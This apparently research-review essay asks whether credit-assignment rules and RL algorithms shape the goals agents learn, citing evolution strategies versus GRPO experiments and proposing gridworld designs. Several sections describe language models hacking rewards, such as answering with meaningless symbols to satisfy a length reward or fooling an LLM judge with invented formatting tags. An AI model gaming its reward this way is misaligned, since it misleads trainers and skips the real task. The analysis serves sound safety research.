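Song and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents with each rule on three classic control tasks (Acrobot, MountainCar and CartPole). Both kinds of agent used the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the same formula for the target value of each prediction. The agents trained with prospective configuration earned more reward during training than those trained with backpropagation.

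Song and colleagues' comparison comes close to changing how credit is assigned across connections while keeping how it is assigned over time fixed. The separation is imperfect because each agent collected its own experience and calculated its targets from its own predictions. They ran three seeds per rule and chose each rule's learning rate according to the reward earned. They reported only the reward, not which goals the agents pursued.

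Bellec and colleagues adapted e-prop to an actor-critic method and trained it on two Atari games. The critic's prediction error is the broadcast reward signal. Each neuron also receives its own learning signal, which makes the updates less noisy than those of a plain three-factor rule. The agent learned from one game at a time, without replaying stored experience or running many copies in parallel, which are common ways to keep such training stable. Episodes started short and grew longer during training.

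In Pong, the agent reached a competitive score, averaged over five runs. In Fishing Derby, the agent has to catch fish before its opponent does and keep them away from a shark. It performed as well there as reference agents trained with backpropagation through time. In a sample game, Bellec and colleagues saw it switch between collecting fish and evading the shark.

As with the other Atari agents, we can't tell the agent's goal from its score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the e-prop agent's neurons communicated in pulses and the reference agents' neurons did not. To compare goals, an experimenter would have to train the same network with each rule separately and then separate the fish from a likely proxy.

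Recent work has made such an experiment more practical. In *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025), each layer estimates the value of an action from its own activity, without receiving errors from later layers. This method outperformed conventional value-based methods with backpropagation in most games, so an agent trained with a local rule need not be less competent than one trained with backpropagation. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) searches for new rules, partly for use on hardware where layers could learn in parallel and use less energy. It writes each layer's loss as a short polynomial of local quantities, such as weights and activity. An experimenter could change one term at a time, which could be useful for studying goals.

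### The rule or the network?

A new learning rule may not make much difference. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an argument that networks prefer simple features because of their design, including how each neuron responds to its input, rather than because of how they learn. Even networks with random weights show this preference. If the argument is right, networks with the same design may well learn the same proxy under two different rules. But design can't determine everything, because agents with the same design came to rely on different colour channels in the yellow-line maze.

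Studies differ on whether the learning rule affects how closely artificial networks resemble brain activity. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (2025) found that networks trained with e-prop resembled neural recordings about as closely as equally accurate networks trained with backpropagation through time. The network's design and starting conditions could matter more than the rule. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that training made image-recognition networks less like the early visual cortex, and that this effect was systematically larger with backpropagation than with local rules.

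The second result may partly reflect how much each network had learned, since a rule that changes a network less will tend to preserve more of its original structure. In any case, two networks can pursue the same outcome even if one resembles the brain more than the other. Accuracy, curvature, learning speed and similarity to brain activity describe how a network learns or what it contains, but measuring them does not show which outcome an agent would choose.

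### Rats that approach the cue or the food

An experiment with rats comes closer to the question of goals. A lever appears, and food then arrives in a tray elsewhere in the cage, whatever the rat does. After many repetitions, some rats approach the lever, while others go to the tray. Researchers call the first group *sign-trackers* and the second *goal-trackers*, although "goal" here only means the place where the food arrives. Both groups get the same food, so the reward favours neither habit.

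Flagel and colleagues found in 2011 that rats need dopamine in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens core to learn sign-tracking, but not to learn goal-tracking, according to *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, a later paper from the same group. Many neuroscientists think this chemical carries a prediction error like the one in an actor-critic method. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, reports that the dopamine response in sign-trackers gradually moves from the food to the lever, as a prediction error would. In goal-trackers the response stays with the food, even though they have learned that the lever predicts food.

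Two learning processes may have given the rats different goals, which would suit shard theory. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reproduces both habits in a computer model with two learning systems. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports a test close to a goal probe, in which sign-tracking persisted after experimenters had made the food less valuable to the rats, as if the lever had become attractive in its own right. But *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later study by Derman and colleagues contested this difference between sign-tracking and goal-tracking.

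The experiment is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison of learning algorithms because nobody assigned a learning rule to each rat. Sign-tracking seems to be a fairly stable trait, so the two groups may also differ in attention, motivation or earlier experience. Once their habits diverge, they also gather different experience, since one group spends its time at the lever and the other at the tray.

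Blocking dopamine doesn't isolate learning either. In another experiment, researchers gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug after the rats had acquired their habits. The drug weakened sign-tracking, more so at higher doses, and had almost no effect on goal-tracking. Dopamine therefore affects whether a rat performs sign-tracking as well as whether it learns to, whereas an artificial agent's learning rule has no effect once training stops.

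Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, trained some rats with a lever, which encourages sign-tracking, and others with a clicking sound, which encourages goal-tracking. This avoided comparing rats predisposed to different habits, but it meant that the two groups received different cues.

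## Evolution strategies against policy gradients in language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing billions of parameters at random can improve a large language model. This had seemed hopeless, and until recently researchers had mostly used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million parameters. The paper also compared evolution strategies with a policy-gradient method on a reward that a model could easily exploit. The policy-gradient method sometimes produced a model that answered questions with meaningless symbols, but evolution strategies did not. The version that appeared at ICML in 2026 lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of evolution strategies.

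### Credit for tokens or for whole models

The policy-gradient method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that has become standard for training language models. It has no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

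where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. GRPO makes every token more probable in answers with a positive score and less probable in answers with a negative one, with a limit on each update like PPO's. If four answers earn 0, −10, −20 and −30, their scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in the best answer gets the same score, whether or not it helped.

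Qiu and colleagues run evolution strategies with only 30 noisy copies of the model, where copy $n$ has the noise $\sigma\varepsilon_n$ added to its parameters. Each copy answers the prompts by always picking its most probable next token. The method standardises the copies' rewards in the same way as GRPO, which gives scores $Z_n$, and then updates the original model:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

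GRPO compares different answers from one model, while evolution strategies compare copies of the model with different weights. As in the gridworlds, evolution strategies use only the total reward, so they can also reward a model for how several answers fit together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and a second answer about its own knowledge. Each copy gives both answers and receives a single reward for the pair.

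### A reward for short answers

In the central experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to give short answers. The reward was

$$R = -\,\lvert \text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s) \rvert$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $s$ is the shortest correct answer, and len counts characters. They used only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reference answers were "8" and "No".

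This reward ignores what the answer says. For the sum, "8", "7" and "%" all earn 0, the highest possible reward, while "3+5=8" earns −4. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition that covers such cases. Let $J$ be a policy's average reward and $J^*$ its average score on what the designers actually want. The reward is hackable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

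$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

A model that replies "3+5=8" and one that replies "%" both meet this condition. The learning algorithm affects only whether training reaches the exploit, as with Krueger and colleagues' hidden incentives.

Qiu and colleagues trained for 1,000 iterations with four seeds per setting, generating 30 answers per prompt with both methods. They tested the models on eight other prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", and rescaled the reward so that 1 is the best possible and 0 means an answer 2,000 characters away from the right length.

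They also measured how far each model had drifted from the original. If the trained model gives a token probability $p$ and the original gives it $p_0$, the estimate for that token is

$$\frac{p_0}{p} - \log\frac{p_0}{p} - 1$$

which is 0 if the probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. Averaged over tokens, this estimates the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. GRPO often includes a penalty on this drift, with a weight $\beta$. The evolution strategies had no such penalty. The table gives averages and standard deviations across runs for the settings with an average reward above 0.85.

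| Method | Reward | Drift | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some cases |
| GRPO, $\beta$ = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some cases |
| GRPO, $\beta$ = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, $\beta$ = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma$ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
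| Evolution strategies, $\sigma$ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

With no penalty or a very small one, GRPO "sometimes" produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many runs did this. A larger penalty prevented it, but Qiu and colleagues expect the right size to vary by task. Evolution strategies reached similar or higher rewards without a penalty and never produced nonsense.

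The claim that evolution strategies "never" led to nonsense is based on only eight runs at the two settings in the table. If they led to nonsense in one run out of five, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing none in eight runs. All the runs also started from the same pretrained model.

The drift figures are hard to interpret because Qiu and colleagues' averages exclude the models that exploited the reward. The first two rows therefore cover only the GRPO runs that did not exploit it. This exclusion may explain why GRPO seems to drift less without a penalty than with one, but the runs vary so much that the difference could also be due to chance. Among the remaining runs, GRPO without a penalty and evolution strategies with the larger noise drifted about equally far.

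The omitted models matter most here. If they drifted much further than any model trained with evolution strategies, evolution strategies might also produce nonsense when pushed that far. An experimenter could check this by comparing models with the same reward and the same drift. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) does part of this for image generators. It trains models with each method until they reach about the same aesthetics score, then compares them on other measures. Qiu and colleagues saved a version of each model every 200 iterations, so they may already have suitable pairs.

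### Narrow exploits and broad neighbourhoods

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that evolution strategies optimise a whole neighbourhood of models. If $F(\theta)$ is the reward of a model with parameters $\theta$, the method raises

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)]$$

which is the average reward of the model's noisy copies. An exploit that works only at very precise parameter settings has poor neighbours, so its average is low.

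A landscape with one parameter shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a peak in the reward has height $h$ and the shape of a bell curve with width $w$. After averaging over the noise, its height is

$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the intended behaviour has height 1 and width $2\sigma$, and an exploit has height 2 and width $\sigma/10$. Their averaged heights are 0.89 and 0.20, so evolution strategies favour the intended behaviour even though the exploit's reward is twice as high. If the exploit is as wide as the intended behaviour, its averaged height is 1.79 and evolution strategies favour it instead.

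The idea comes from *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). In one of its test landscapes, the reward rises towards a central point but drops to zero in a small hole around it. With a lot of noise, evolution strategies settled in the middle of the hole, where the reward is lowest, because most of the noisy copies landed in the high-reward area around it. With very little noise, evolution strategies stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did. The central model, which is the one people use, can therefore score badly even when most of the noisy copies around it score well.

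Lehman and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to walk with evolution strategies, with TRPO, and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best individuals. All three used the same network of about 167,000 weights. When the researchers added random noise to the weights of similarly skilled walkers, those trained with evolution strategies were much more robust. The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it also changes weights at random but doesn't optimise the average result of those changes. The comparison suggests that optimising the average produces the robustness. However, robustness to changed weights is different from good behaviour in new situations.

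Whether exploits really are narrow is a separate question, and work on *gradient regularization* provides some evidence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept a policy-gradient method but subtracted a penalty for steepness:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

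The penalty is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot, so it steers training towards flatter regions.

In one test, a small language model solved school maths problems and another language model judged its answers. Without regularization, the model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, so the judge's scores rose while true accuracy collapsed. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a penalty on drift and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. In a smaller model, the gradient became steeper as exploitation began.

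This is better evidence than the short-answer experiment that flatness matters, because the underlying algorithm stayed the same. But Ackermann and colleagues' proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly holds for language. They also warn that a flawed reward may have flat exploits, in which case their method could make matters worse.

They measured sharpness by adding random noise to a model's parameters 32 times and recording the largest drop in reward. The same test on Qiu and colleagues' models would show whether those that print symbols are at sharper peaks in reward than those that answer properly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for their explanation of why the methods behave so differently.

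### Why evolution strategies might exploit rewards too

Sceptics reply that evolution strategies are another way to estimate which direction raises the reward, so they should find exploits about as often as policy gradients do. This is clearly right when the noise is very small, because the averaged reward is then almost the same as the ordinary one. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) answered Lehman and colleagues by proving that the method converges to a form of finite differences, which estimates a slope by changing the parameters and measuring the effect. If that result applies at the noise levels used on language models, the neighbourhood explanation is much weaker.

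A single update shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one of the 30 copies finds an exploit and the other 29 all earn the same lower reward. Whatever the size of the gap, the exploiting copy's standardised score is $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4, and each of the others scores about −0.19. Qiu and colleagues set the learning rate to half the noise scale, so the update moves the model towards the exploiting copy by

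$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{29}}{30} \approx 0.09$$

or 9% of the way. If the exploit works over a wide region, more of the next 30 copies will find it, and the model will keep moving towards it. If the region is narrow, the next copies will probably miss it. The method therefore offers no protection against a broad exploit, and sceptics see no general reason why exploits should be more fragile than intended behaviour. A habit of printing one symbol whatever the question might be quite robust.

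The nonsense may also have a simpler explanation. GRPO sampled its answers at random during training, while the noisy copies always gave their most probable token. With two prompts, 30 answers each and 1,000 iterations, GRPO could sample 60,000 answers. A symbol that the original model would give once in 10,000 answers would come up about six times, earn the maximum reward and become more likely. Under evolution strategies, that symbol would never appear unless the noise made it some copy's most probable token. Qiu and colleagues mention this difference alongside the neighbourhood explanation. Letting the copies sample their answers would help to separate the two explanations.

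GRPO's usual formula may also contribute. It divides each answer's score by its number of tokens, so a one-token answer with a score of 1.34 puts the whole 1.34 on that token, while a 50-token answer with the same score puts 0.027 on each. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), this creates a bias towards short answers that can lead to reward hacking. In an experiment that rewards brevity, an answer consisting of a single symbol benefits most. If the nonsense disappeared when the experimenters stopped dividing by length, the cause would be that division rather than policy gradients in general.

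### What brevity shows about goals

The model that prints symbols has not clearly acquired a different goal from the model that answers "Paris". Both learned to write little, which the reward favoured, but only the second kept the older habit of answering the question, which the reward neither required nor penalised. So the experiment is mainly about which existing behaviour survives training.

The short correct answers are ambiguous too. A model may be giving the shortest correct answer, or it may be keeping to a few characters and answering correctly only when a correct answer fits. If asked to name all seven days of the week, a model doing the first would list them all, while a model doing the second would give a shorter, incomplete answer. The test prompts couldn't distinguish the two behaviors, because the longest reference answer, "Paris", has only five characters.

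The models also did not learn brevity very thoroughly. The best average rescaled reward was 0.919, which means that answers missed the right length by 162 characters on average. The rewards clustered near the maximum, so a minority of long answers probably accounts for most of this error. An experimenter would have to find out which prompts still produced long answers before inferring a goal from the short ones.

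### Forgetting

If evolution strategies preserve behaviour that the reward ignores, they should preserve a model's other abilities. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the method is less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails, but they didn't test this. Results from later studies conflict on whether the method preserves even ordinary skills.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With evolution strategies, its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 iterations, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000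 times as far as GRPO.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, with no penalty on drift for either method. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the model gained 2.2 points with evolution strategies and lost 1.3 with GRPO.

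Their measurements on the first task agreed with those of Qiu and colleagues in that evolution strategies changed the model's answers slightly less than GRPO did (0.21 against 0.38). But evolution strategies changed its answers on other tasks more. Relative to the change on the trained task, the change on other tasks averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, though the figure for evolution strategies varied widely across the three seeds. A drift measurement on prompts similar to the training prompts, like the one in the short-answer experiment, could easily miss these changes on other tasks.

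Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement of the parameters as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the reward, and in those directions each update adds noise that nothing corrects. After $T$ updates with $N$ copies and $d$ parameters, the expected squared distance is

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

The formula gives a distance of about 87 for their learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 copies, and they measured 87.3. For four tasks and 400 updates it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. Almost all of the distance is therefore noise, and it keeps growing after the reward stops improving, as the HellaSwag losses did.

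The noise may still be harmless. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, also found that evolution strategies moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO, but the models generally maintained their performance on other tasks. Resetting the 78% to 93% of changed parameters that had moved least preserved most of the gains on the trained task. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set.

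| Study | Training data | Other abilities after evolution strategies | Other abilities after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | 200 Countdown puzzles | Declined steadily | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | 200 examples for each of four tasks | One test fell, another rose | One test rose slightly, another fell slightly |
| Ba and colleagues | Large sets of maths problems | Mostly preserved | Mostly preserved, but with less varied answers |

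Overfitting is a plausible explanation, since both studies that found losses used 200 examples per task. Hoy and colleagues also saw much more forgetting of earlier tasks with 300 iterations per task than with 100. But random drift could produce the same pattern if long training on a small task adds noise but nothing useful. Abdi and colleagues have released their models, so a researcher could undo the smallest parameter changes and see whether the HellaSwag score recovers. If it does, the drift caused at least part of the loss.

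Given this drift, evolution strategies may avoid a narrow exploit but still change, more or less at random, how the model behaves in situations that training never covered. The short-answer experiment couldn't test this.

### Breadth of reasoning

The follow-ups' results are more consistent on another side effect. Policy-gradient training tends to make a model's answers more alike, while evolution strategies keep them more varied. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct.

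*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on maths problems, using models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning usually did better when models had one attempt at each problem, but evolution strategies typically matched it with two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, some original models also did better than their versions trained with reinforcement learning. For the largest models, the paper used published reinforcement-learning models instead of training new ones, so the models compared may have differed in more than the algorithm.

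Ba and colleagues matched the amount of computation and found the same pattern. After training on school maths, GRPO fell below the original model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons. To explain the advantage of evolution strategies, they start from the noisy copies. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, one answer from each succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.91$$

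whereas two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time reach only 0.75. Under certain conditions, the updated central model keeps some of this advantage.

Some of the scores are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. GPQA, one of the tests Ba and colleagues used, consists of multiple-choice science questions with four options. Random guessing would pick the right option at least once in 32 tries more than 99.9% of the time, so a high score on GPQA may just mean that the model varies its choice. The maths results don't have this problem, because a model is unlikely to guess a numerical answer.

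Greater variety could make a model safer or less safe. If a model finds an exploit during GRPO training, it may end up doing little else. A model trained with evolution strategies keeps more of its rare answers, which could include exploits as well as unusual correct solutions. Someone who draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward might select an exploit that would rarely appear in a single answer. Pass@k counts only correct answers, so an experimenter would have to count exploits separately.

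### How much depends on the implementation

As with the two versions of DQN on Procgen, implementations of the same algorithm can give very different results, so one implementation of each algorithm isn't enough for a comparison. On Countdown, with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% accuracy for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues used Qiu's implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO, and reported 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO's score differed by more than 40 points between the two laboratories, far more than the gap between the algorithms in either.

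The other comparisons of algorithms in language models also change more than the credit rule. Ackermann and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. They used a summarisation task in which a fixed model served as the true standard. In a model with 1 billion parameters, GRPO's summaries beat reference summaries 62.2% of the time and DPO's did so 45.9% of the time. In a related model with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 68.5% and 68.0%. GRPO trained on new summaries it generated itself, while DPO trained on a fixed collection, so the two methods differed in their training data as well as their updates.

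*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses the same reward function for GRPO and for an evolutionary search for loopholes in simulated institutions. The evolutionary search uses another language model to combine and mutate written strategies, and does not change the parameters of the model that wrote them. It can therefore show whether selection on the same reward finds loopholes without gradient updates, but not whether training a model with evolution strategies would make it inclined to look for them.

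## A design that would isolate credit assignment

Swapping one named algorithm for another changes too much at once to isolate the effect of credit assignment. A crossed design, which combines every option for one factor with every option for another, could separate more of the influences. A smaller experiment within a single algorithm could then check the result.

### Two factors and sixteen arms

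The experiment would vary both the learning algorithm (a DQN-type agent, Sarsa, REINFORCE, PPO, a model-based planner or evolution strategies) and the rule that changes the network's weights (backpropagation, feedback alignment or a three-factor rule). Each of the first five algorithms would be tested with all three rules. Evolution strategies need no separate weight rule because they change all the weights together, so they would form a single arm, bringing the total to 16 arms.

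The two factors correspond to the two senses of credit assignment. The algorithm determines the error signal for each action (credit over time), and the weight rule determines which connections that signal changes (credit across the network). If agents trained with the same algorithm pursue different things under different weight rules, credit across the network probably matters. If the differences follow the algorithm instead, credit over time could be the cause, but so could experience, competence or tuning.

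The cheese maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built would suit this experiment. A mouse has 128 steps to find the cheese on a 13-by-13 grid, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives three maps, which show the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Every arm would give a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and use the same discount factor, 0.999. Evolution strategies can use a discount too, if the experimenter scores each copy by its discounted reward.

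Every agent would use the same small network, with one output for each of the four moves. The network has to be small because feedback alignment gets worse with depth, and the grid may also have to shrink before agents trained with the three-factor rule can find the cheese at all. PPO's critic would have its own network. The agents can start from the same weights but won't start with the same behaviour, because a DQN agent usually picks the move with the highest output, while a PPO agent uses the outputs to set probabilities and often picks other moves.

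The planner is the hardest to match. One option is to give it the true rules of movement and let the shared network learn only the immediate reward of each move. The planner would then search for the route with the highest predicted reward, so search, rather than learning, would connect early moves with later reward. The planner could still pursue a proxy if the network had learned to expect reward in the corner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that a better model of how the world changes could make this worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

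### Four controls and their costs

The agents should be equally good at the task before their goals are compared. The experimenter could stop each run when its average reward reaches, say, 90% of the best possible, instead of after a fixed number of steps. Only levels with the cheese in the corner should count towards this threshold. If other levels counted, an agent that pursues the cheese outside the corner would reach the threshold sooner, so the stopping point would depend partly on the goal being measured. The drawbacks are that slow learners get more updates than fast ones, and that poor performance in one condition can force the experimenter to lower the threshold for all.

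Exploration is harder to equalise than a single rate of random moves would allow, because DQN's preferences change so often during training and evolution strategies vary weights rather than moves. It makes more sense to match what the agents find. The experimenter could count how often each agent reaches cheese away from the corner during training, and adjust the exploration settings until the counts are similar. But this means using the algorithms differently from the way people normally do. Random moves also change the values that Sarsa learns, as in the cliff task, so the experimenter should gradually reduce them to zero before training ends.

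A stricter control is to train the agents on the same records of states, moves and rewards. DQN-type agents and the planner can learn from records produced by any agent. Sarsa can use them if they include the next move, but it learns the value of the behaviour that produced them rather than its own. REINFORCE and PPO would need corrections for moves that their own policies rarely make. Evolution strategies can't use such records. Each agent would have to supply part of the shared pool, since the tandem experiments showed that agents that learn only from another agent's records often play badly.

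Equal tuning means that each arm gets the same number of trial settings, say 30 with three seeds each. The experimenter would choose among them by the reward earned on ordinary levels, never by behaviour in the probes. That makes 90 runs per arm and 1,440 in total. PPO would still have an advantage, because its usual settings reflect years of earlier tuning. Tuning will also give the arms different step sizes, and step size alone can affect generalization. The experimenter should therefore repeat some of the backpropagation arms with steps as short as the three-factor rule's.

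An experiment can't apply all of these controls at once. Agents whose training stops at the same reward will usually have had different amounts of experience. Agents that learn from a shared pool no longer depend on their own exploration, and some of the algorithms can't use the pool unless they are changed into different algorithms. Agents that are equally well tuned will have different learning rates.

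The best compromise may be to run the experiment twice. In one version, all 16 arms would collect their own experience, with matched reward and equal tuning. In the other, only the DQN-type, Sarsa and planner arms would run, and they would share their experience. If a difference between these three algorithms appears in the first version and disappears in the second, differences in their experience probably caused it. For the policy-gradient arms, the experimenter would have to rely on the counts of misplaced cheese, which are weaker evidence.

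### Varying only how far back credit flows

A cleaner test would keep PPO throughout and vary a single number, the trace parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. It sets how far a surprising reward reaches back to earlier actions. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the target for learning, $G_t^{\lambda}$, is a weighted average of forecasts that look different distances ahead. The forecast for $n$ steps adds up the real rewards of those steps and uses the critic's estimate for everything after them. The one-step forecast has a weight of $1-\lambda$, and each extra step multiplies the weight by $\lambda$. Subtracting the critic's estimate for the present state from this average gives the credit for the action at step $t$, which we can rewrite as

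$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Here $\delta$ is the critic's prediction error, as in the actor-critic rule. An error $k$ steps later therefore counts with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$.

Keys-and-chests suits this test because the agent earns nothing for a key until it opens a chest. Suppose an agent picks up a key and opens a chest 20 steps later. With a discount of 0.999, the share of the prediction error at the chest that directly credits picking up the key is as follows:

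| $\lambda$ | Share that reaches the key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | About one millionth |
| 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 (the usual setting) | 35% |
| 1 | 98% |

With $\lambda$ at 0, credit can reach the key only through the critic. Once the critic has learned that a mouse with a key is usually about to open a chest, picking up a key raises the critic's estimate and so receives credit immediately. This might make the agent more attached to keys, because the critic may value a key even when no chest is left to open. But a high $\lambda$ might also increase the attachment, because it reinforces every key pickup that came before a chest. Since the theory doesn't predict a direction, a consistent change either way would count as an effect.

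Varying only $\lambda$ isolates credit assignment better than comparing algorithms does, because the network, exploration method and reward stay the same. If the critic were perfectly accurate, $\lambda$ would not change the average update. Changing $\lambda$ affects how the agent learns to get reward, but not how much reward the best policy would earn.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They measured attachment to keys by the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. That number is also high for an agent that is good at collecting keys but bad at reaching chests. A better measure would be the number of extra steps the agent takes to fetch keys when it already has enough for all the remaining chests. This would exclude keys that happen to lie on the best route.

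One serious confound is that a higher $\lambda$ may make an agent generalize more broadly, which could change its attachment to keys even if the reach of credit had no effect of its own. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) trained networks to predict reward from a skilled agent's play on Atari games, using different values of $\lambda$. In Ms. Pac-Man, the closer $\lambda$ was to 1, the more similar the network's updates would be for neighbouring moments of the game.

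Changing the distance between keys and chests could help separate the two explanations. The weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ falls quickly with distance when $\lambda$ is 0.8 but hardly at all when it is 1. If the reach of credit matters, the difference between these settings should grow with distance. Broader generalization would not obviously have that effect. The experimenter should also measure how similar the updates are in each run.

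Testing five values of $\lambda$ 82 times each would take 410 runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about an hour per run for this game on one A100 graphics processor, so the test would take about 410 hours of computing, not counting tuning. It would take about 12,300 hours with Langosco and colleagues' original version, which took about 30 hours per run on an older processor.

### Moving the goal and mixing the levels

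The basic test in the cheese maze moves the cheese away from the corner and records whether the mouse reaches the cheese first, the corner first, or neither. Only levels in which the mouse can reach each without passing through the other should count. A competent run is proxy-seeking if the mouse goes to the corner first in more than half of these levels. The experimenter should also report the full range of scores, because a run at 51% is very different from one at 99%.

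A richer probe would use the coloured shapes that Brown and Young tested in pairs. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training. It gives an object with features $\phi$ the score

$$\phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ is a list of ten numbers that change during training. The matrix $S$ describes how quickly agents come to value each colour or shape, and how training on one feature affects the value of another. One set of 57 fitted numbers described all 298 of their PPO agents. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on a single object, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects in turn.

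An experimenter could train DQN agents in the same mazes and fit a separate $S$ to them. If PPO's matrix predicted the DQN agents' choices as well as their own matrix did, the algorithm would have had little effect on which features agents value. This test would summarise 276 pairs of objects in one comparison, but it would need several seeds for each training history, whereas Brown and Young used one.

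The experimenter also has to choose how often the cheese appears away from the corner in training. Nearly every agent in every arm may go to the corner if the cheese is never elsewhere, or to the cheese if it often is, and either result would hide a difference between algorithms. Raising the frequency in steps, for example from 0.1% to 1%, 3% and 10%, would show when each algorithm's agents switch from the corner to the cheese. Running every arm at every frequency would take a lot of compute, so a pilot could first find a frequency at which PPO gives mixed results.

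Another way to vary the training levels is to widen the area where the reward can appear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. The corresponding area in Langosco and colleagues' maze had to be quite large, so a setting that works in one game may not work in another.

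### Making the outcome worthless

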